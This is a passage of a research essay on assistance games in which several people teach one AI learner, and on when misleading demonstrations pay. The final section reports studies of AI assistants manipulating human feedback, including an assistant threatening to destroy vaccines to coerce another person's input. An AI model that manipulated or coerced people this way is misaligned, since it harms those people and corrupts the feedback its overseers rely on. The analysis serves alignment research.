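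Research on assistance games treats this kind of learning as a game between a human and an assistant. In the usual definition, given in *AssistanceZero* (2025), both maximise the same reward function, but only the human knows it, so the assistant has to infer it from the human's actions. The human may choose an action partly to teach the assistant, but has no reason to mislead it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) still assume one human, and prove that even when the human and assistant share a reward function, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best attainable reward, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false.

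In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), one learner assists several people. It watches them act, infers what each wants, and acts to maximise the sum of their returns. Each person cares only about their own return, so they can gain by misleading the learner. If demonstrating has little effect on a person's own return, the impossibility theorems about voting also apply.

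Fickinger and colleagues tested this in a simulated 5-by-6 grid. The learner pooled the trajectories of two people and looked for rewards that would lead it to encounter each feature of the grid as often as the two people had on average. If one person shows 4 visits to some feature and the other wants the average to be 10, the second should show 16. This is the same overshooting as in Wu and colleagues' game between influencers. The second person did best by showing what she liked when their tastes overlapped, but did better with a misleading trajectory when they didn't. A program can find such a trajectory quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't protect the learner.

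### What a false demonstration costs

Suppose a source demonstrates for $D$ rounds and the learner then runs for $L$ rounds. If a false demonstration costs the source $\ell$ per round and the resulting policy gains it $g$ per round, lying pays when

$$L\,g > D\,\ell.$$

In the running example, suppose the three sources take turns controlling the assistant for 10 rounds each, choosing among the four corner policies. The learner counts each source's most frequent choice as its vote and adopts the policy with the most votes, breaking ties at random. (These calculations are new.) If all three sources are honest, each votes for a different policy, and C's expected reward is (−3 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1/3 per round. If C instead demonstrates (−1, +1), that policy wins and C gets 1 per round, a gain of 2/3. But C loses 2 per round while demonstrating, because it gets 1 instead of the 3 its favourite policy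 would give it.

If the learner runs for 20 rounds, C gains 13.3 from the lie but loses 20, so it should be honest. If the learner runs for 100 rounds, C gains 66.7 and still loses only 20, so it should lie. In this case the lie would help the group, because it raises the total return under the learner from 2/3 to 2 per round. Making sources lose something when they lie preserves honesty, but honesty doesn't always produce the best policy.

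However, C needs to lie in only six rounds out of ten to change its most frequent choice, and it loses 12 by doing so. C then gains overall from lying even if the learner runs for just 20 rounds.

Fickinger and colleagues allow for this in their guarantee. A source has to give up its favourite option in at least half of its rounds to change its vote. If it loses at least $\ell$ each time and can gain at most $G$ per round afterwards, lying can't pay when

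$$D > \frac{2LG}{\ell}.$$

When the learner acts for a single round ($L = 1$), voting by demonstration makes honesty a dominant strategy without making anyone a dictator or limiting the outcome to two options.

The condition is hard to meet. A's return can differ by as much as 8 between policies, while its second choice is only 2 worse than its first. For the condition to hold for A, the demonstrations must last more than eight times as long as the learner's own run. The sources also mustn't respond to one another's demonstrations. Since every source experiences every round, B could offer to run C's favorite policy during B's own turns if C casts a false vote. C might then lose nothing overall by giving a false demonstration.

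### Patient sources

A false demonstration hurts the source first and benefits it later, so a source that discounts the future more heavily has less reason to lie. Suppose C values each round 1% less than the one before, has to lie in every demonstration round to be believed, and expects the learner to run indefinitely. Lying then no longer benefits C overall if the demonstration lasts at least 29 rounds. If C discounts by 0.1% per round, the threshold is 288 rounds.

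*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes a similar trade-off for a seller who learns what to charge a repeat buyer for advertising space. The buyer can give up some profitable purchases early on to get lower prices later. One of the paper's algorithms alternates between rounds that test prices and rounds that use the best price found. The more testing rounds there are, the more a lying buyer has to give up. But if the buyer values future profits as much as present ones, the seller's loss compared with facing a truthful buyer grows in proportion to the number of rounds, whatever algorithm the seller uses.

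A learner that assists several people can always lengthen the demonstrations, but those people then spend longer pursuing their own favourites. In the running example, the total return averages 2/3 per round during honest demonstrations, compared with 2 under the best policy.

### Getting sources to show their second choices

Honest demonstrations also leave out information. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person has a reason to demonstrate it. A learner that chooses between their favourites loses 0.2 every round.

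To obtain a full ranking of $M$ options, Fickinger and colleagues propose a form of shared control:

1. In each of $M$ rounds, every source in turn picks an option.
2. The learner carries out the choice only if that source hasn't picked it before. In round $t$, the option then earns $1/t$ points.
3. After each round, the learner stops with probability $1 - 2^{-1/M}$ and adopts an option at random. Over all the rounds, the chance of this is one half.
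4. If it never stops early, it adopts an option with probability proportional to its points.

Sources prefer to receive rewards sooner, and later rounds may never happen, so each has a reason to pick its options in order of preference. Fickinger and colleagues measure the result by its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best attainable welfare to the expected welfare. They show that with $M$ options, the distortion is at most on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$, assuming that each source's rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. For 100 options, that is about 21, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for a purely random choice.

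The expected result can still be poor. If the three sources in the running example go through all four policies from best to worst, the final policy has an expected total return of 0.12, while the best possible is 2.

Under this method, sources stay honest mainly because of how the final lottery works, not because of what they give up by demonstrating. The lottery amounts to drawing a source at random and then one of its choices, with earlier choices more likely, so moving a worse option up the list only makes that option more likely to be drawn. The published algorithm leaves a loophole, because a source can repeat an earlier pick in the last round and so deny its least favourite option any points. In the example with three options, the first person could raise their expected return from the final lottery from 0.33 to 0.36 this way, while giving up only an option worth nothing to them. The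 learner could prevent this by awarding the missing points itself.

### Collegial mechanisms

A follow-up later that year, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), extends the argument from single choices to whole trajectories. Source $i$ demonstrates the trajectory $\tau_i$ that maximises

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i})\big),$$

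where $g$ turns everyone's demonstrations into the learner's trajectory and $\beta$ is the weight of the demonstration's own consequences. In the earlier example, 10 rounds of demonstration and 100 under the learner correspond to a $\beta$ of 0.1. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism collegial if people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions.

They prove that if rewards are whole numbers no greater than $M$ and $\beta$ exceeds $M$, every source has a dominant strategy under any mechanism. A source that gives an inferior demonstration loses at least 1, weighted by $\beta$, and can gain at most $M$ from the learner. This requires $M$ to limit the reward for a whole trajectory, although the paper defines it as a limit on each step. If each of 40 steps can earn 0 or 1, a source might lose 1 by lying and gain 40, so $\beta$ has to exceed 40. For rewards that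 aren't whole numbers, the threshold for $\beta$ is $M$ divided by the smallest possible loss.

The guarantee therefore applies where the learner's run has the least influence on a source's decision. When $\beta$ is above 40, the run carries less than 1/41 of the total weight in that decision.

Smaller penalties for lying still prevent some lies. Fickinger and colleagues consider a plurality vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaking, where each voter's values add up to 1. If the other two vote for different options, a voter whose favorite is the third expects 1/3 from voting honestly and creating a tie. If the vote affects only the outcome, she gains by switching to her second choice whenever it is worth more than 1/3 to her, which is true for a third of all possible sets of values. When the vote is a demonstration that counts as much to her as the outcome, switching pays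 off for only a ninth of them. A voter with values (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) would gain 0.07 from the outcome by switching but lose 0.10 while demonstrating, so she stays honest. A voter with values (0.45, 0.42, 0.13) would still switch, because she would gain 0.09 and lose only 0.03.

In another simulated grid, a strategic demonstrator became honest once $\beta$ exceeded about 100, and total welfare rose significantly. That threshold has no general meaning because it depends on the units of the program's objective, which weighs rewards against a squared distance between feature counts.

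Fickinger and colleagues also discuss Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. They argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That seems plausible for extreme messages, but people may also hide harmless tastes at work because they fear what colleagues will think. Having to demonstrate a behaviour encourages honesty only if what deters people is their own dislike of it.

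Economists have studied costly lies more generally. The revelation principle, which says that a designer loses nothing by asking for the truth, may fail when lying is costly, because a designer who builds a lie into the rule spares the source the cost of telling it. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) credits Kephart and Conitzer with conditions on these costs under which the principle still holds.

### When behaviour is cheap to fake

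A source can easily fake a short demonstration, and it gains more from doing so the longer the learner will run afterwards. Comparisons of text are an extreme case. A labeler who marks the worse of two replies as better doesn't have to use that reply, so $\beta$ is practically zero. A user who misreports which of two replies she prefers in her own conversation does lose a little, because she has to continue from the one she picked.

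The learner can't easily detect a false demonstration either. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses a player who misleads someone trying to learn its preferences by consistently acting as if it were another type of player. In the running example, C's false demonstration looks exactly like an honest one from B.

There is some evidence that people adapt their behaviour to a learner. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a custom music player and gave them different descriptions of how its algorithm learned. Those told that it mainly tracked "likes" and "dislikes" gave an average of 11.7 of them, compared with 6.4 among those told that it mainly tracked listening time. Average listening time didn't differ significantly between the groups, and the evidence that its spread changed was weak. This is consistent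 with people mostly adjusting signals they can change without giving anything up.

But participants also changed behaviour that required a greater sacrifice. The half who expected personalised recommendations at the end skipped more songs and listened to each for less time than the other half. In a survey, nearly half of all participants said they behave strategically on real platforms. Some ignore content they like so that the platform won't show them too much of it, giving up a little enjoyment now for better recommendations later. These listeners were trying to improve their own recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when they compete over a shared policy.

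### Assistants that manipulate other people's feedback

A source may also misreport because another party's AI system has manipulated it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes how a single learner can get more reward by manipulating the human who teaches it. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, point out that an assistant may also manipulate another assistant's human to change what that other assistant learns.

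In their example, two teams each consist of a human and an assistant, and there are two types of vaccine. A human who puts weight $\theta$ on the first type values $N_1$ vaccines of that type and $N_2$ of the other at

$$\theta N_1 + (1-\theta)N_2.$$

The humans say which type of vaccine they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines, and the other team's human then does best by giving in and withholding honest feedback. A strategyproof aggregation rule wouldn't help, because it removes only the incentives to lie that come from the rule itself, not those that come from outside threats.

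Ward and colleagues propose that assistants assume all humans want similar things, which they call the Shared Value Prior. An assistant can then learn about its own human's preferences from what the other team's human says, so it loses information if it silences that person. They assume that the two humans' values of $\theta$ differ by less than 1/18. Fifty vaccines of each type are always worth 50, while 90 of the first type are worth $90\theta$, which is more only if $\theta$ is above 5/9. If the humans prefer different types, their values of $\theta$ lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so both are between 4/9 and 5/9, and the assistant can infer that 50 of each is better.

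This information isn't worth much. Ninety vaccines of a human's preferred type are worth at least 45 to that human, so switching to 50 of each gains at most 5. If a threat would gain more, the assistant still has a reason to make it. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that influencing a person may be worth more than observing them. The assumption may also be false. In the running example, A and B want opposite things on politics, so an assistant that assumed otherwise would misread both.

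In a longer informal account under the same title, Ward (2022) shows how much manipulation can damage learning. If a manipulator can make any person behave in any way, and its choice doesn't depend on what that person wants, then an observer can't learn anything about the person's preferences from their behaviour. The same is true if no manipulation takes place but the observer can't rule it out.

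Rohin Shah objected in a comment that the remedy is temporary at best, because once an assistant has learned all it can about its own human's preferences, it gains nothing more from watching other people and can start manipulating them. Ward agreed this was a problem and said he wasn't sure he endorsed the assumption. He suggested keeping assistants uncertain for longer, for example by modelling human preferences as changing over time, but had found it hard to think of a more robust solution.
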